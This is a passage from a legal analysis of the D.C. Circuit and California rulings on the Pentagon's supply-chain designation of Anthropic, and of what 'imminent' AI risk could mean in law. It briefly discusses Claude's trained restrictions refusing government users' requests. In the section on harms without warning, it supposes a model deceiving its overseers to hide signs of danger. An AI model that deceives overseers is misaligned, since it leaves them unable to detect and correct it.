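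Lin also compared the alleged danger with what officials did. Michael wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Other parts of the government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

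The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Lin accepted that real urgency can excuse this, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but she found none here. Under her judgment, the department can still stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit judgment

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

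On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's conclusion about risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department uncertain that the model would perform as needed.

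The majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. It had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

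The two courts still drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Lin found that one set of refusals occurred because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic had confirmed, before Hegseth acted, that it had no objection to the overseas operation. She saw no sign of sabotage in these facts, but the majority in Washington concluded that the same events could support a reasonable fear that the product would not work when needed.

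The majority also took a more lenient view of necessity. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each system that used Claude, a process that would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Anthropic argued that ending its contracts in the ordinary way would have harmed its reputation less. The judges replied that an ordinary termination would have been just as stigmatising, because the department could have given the same security reasons for it.

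| Question | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What proves the risk? | A specific basis to suspect covert sabotage | Restrictions trained into the product, whatever the motive |
| What proves necessity? | Reasoned consideration of milder measures | A reasonable preference for a clean break |
| What excuses a hearing beforehand? | Specific facts showing urgency | The need to act quickly, with a war about to begin |
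| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a failed contract negotiation |

The majority's reading of necessity would be a problem in a case about catastrophic risk. A complete ban is nearly always faster and more certain than a targeted measure, so if speed and certainty are enough to rule out the alternatives, an authority can nearly always show that a ban is necessary. A German or Canadian court would still have to weigh the ban's burden against its benefit, but these American statutes do not require that.

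Lin's reading also has a weakness, because an authority can satisfy a duty to discuss alternatives by writing a longer memorandum. But the duty still gives a judge something to check, much like the requirements in *Pfizer*, and it may lead an official to notice that a milder measure would work.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "or otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because the words before it describe sabotage and malice. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. The objection is persuasive because, if the government can designate nearly every supplier, the necessity finding is the main limit on its power, and the majority made that finding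 easy to support.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Such petitions rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

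### What "imminent" could mean

Both supply-chain statutes allow an exclusion without a finding about when the harm will occur. Urgency matters only if the government wants to act before hearing from the company. Two proposals would make timing part of the test. The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide, and would count a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold and an independent judge. In an essay published days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a government power to block models that present "unacceptable risks" according to an outside assessment, a standard with no timing requirement.

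In everyday use, a harm is imminent if it is about to happen. Suppose experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent over ten years, spread evenly. The chance in any one month is about 1 in 1,140. A judge who asks each month whether a catastrophe is likely that month will always answer no, even in the month when one happens.

American environmental law has looser definitions. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), a case about pesticides, the D.C. Circuit held that a hazard is "imminent" if serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two that the normal procedure would take, even if it is not a crisis. This definition helps when ordinary regulation is slow, but it still requires a substantial likelihood, and in the example above the chance over two years is only about 2 percent.

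In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court said that an "imminent" threat must be present now, although its effects may come later. This reading suits AI better, because a model on sale that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a present threat even if nobody knows when someone will use it. But a court would then be asking whether a dangerous model exists, and the imminence requirement would add little to the test.

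### Harms that give no warning

A strict imminence rule works only if the warning comes early enough for officials to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test took 15.4 hours. An authority that noticed a similar attack halfway through would have less than eight hours to collect evidence, persuade a judge and have the model shut down. The shutdown itself may be quick, since Anthropic withdrew its models within hours in the June episode. But a developer can do this only while the model runs on computers it controls. If anyone can download the weights, an order against the developer does little to stop others from running the model.

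A biological attack would probably develop more slowly, but most of the preparation could be invisible. A novice might get instructions from a model in March and release a pathogen in September. If the first clear sign is sick patients, suspending the model will not stop the epidemic, though it might prevent a second attack. Loss of control is even harder to detect, because a model that deceives its overseers would hide the signs a judge needs to order a suspension.

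In the case on terrorist sleepers, German judges accepted that waiting for an immediate danger would usually mean acting too late. A legislature could likewise define an AI danger as imminent if waiting any longer would probably remove the last good chance to prevent the harm. Imminence would then depend on how fast officials can respond rather than on when the disaster would occur. But an authority could claim that every model release is its last chance to act. The authority should therefore have to say what it could no longer do after the release, such as recall weights the public has downloaded.

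An imminence requirement protects against some abuses. It prevents an authority from suspending a model indefinitely because of a general worry, and it makes officials identify a particular model, harm and period. If the period passes without new evidence, the reason for the suspension is gone. The requirement also blocks the easiest way to abuse expected-value reasoning, which is to describe a bigger disaster, because describing a bigger disaster doesn't show that it will happen sooner.

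Judges can also test claims of urgency against what the government does. Hegseth described Anthropic as a threat to national security but planned to keep using its services for up to six months. Lin saw no urgency in the record. The judges in Washington accepted that the government needed to act quickly, partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. How much an imminence requirement protects a company therefore depends on how willing the judge is to question the government's account.

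Under the proposed severity threshold, the size of a feared harm stops mattering once it exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion. On a strict reading, an authority could act against a near-certain attack that would injure 60 people next week, but not against a 1 percent chance next week of an epidemic that would kill millions. Under the German sliding scale, the epidemic's greater severity could justify acting at the lower probability. The $1 billion threshold is also fairly low for cyberattacks. American officials put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya malware, which spread without AI, at about $10 billion.

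### How far each kind of evidence would go

The table gives the probable result if the government tried to use each standard against a dangerous model. The supply-chain statutes would only allow it to exclude the model from government work.

| Standard | Warning evidence only | Test evidence added | Incident evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls: the activity may involve weapons of mass destruction | Doubtful | Probably met for weapons-related outputs | Met if the incident involved such weapons |
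| Section 3252, as Lin reads it | Not met | Not met without signs of sabotage | Met if the supplier was responsible for sabotage |
| Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit reads it | Doubtful | Arguable if the supplier's own design causes the danger | Probably met if the supplier's own design caused the incident |
| Imminence, strict reading | Not met | Rarely met | Met while an attack continues or another is close |
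| Imminence, last-chance reading | Doubtful | Arguable before an irreversible release | Probably met if the cause remains |

The supply-chain standards depend on what the supplier does to its product, and a developer that loses control of a model has not sabotaged anything. The California reading would therefore not cover loss of control, the accident that many researchers fear most. The D.C. Circuit's reading might cover it, but only by stretching "manipulate" to include an unintended result of training. Congress would do better to write a statute about dangerous models than to rely on either reading.

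Test evidence is most useful under the last-chance reading, provided a judge can examine how reliable the test was. An authority with results like those for Zero Energy could ask for a short suspension before a developer publishes a model's weights, and use the time to check whether safeguards or defensive patches would be enough. It could not justify the same order with a survey of experts, because a survey would give no reason to stop that particular model now.

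None of these standards would support the example logging duty, which is permanent and covers customers whose models nobody has tested. The duty should not have to meet an imminence test, because it is meant to give officials information before a danger is close. It also restricts developers much less than a suspension, which calls for an exception like the one in *Edmond* for roadblocks against an imminent attack. Once the log existed, though, a company facing suspension could cite it at the necessity step and argue that the authority already knew about the training run and could have asked for a safety test months earlier.
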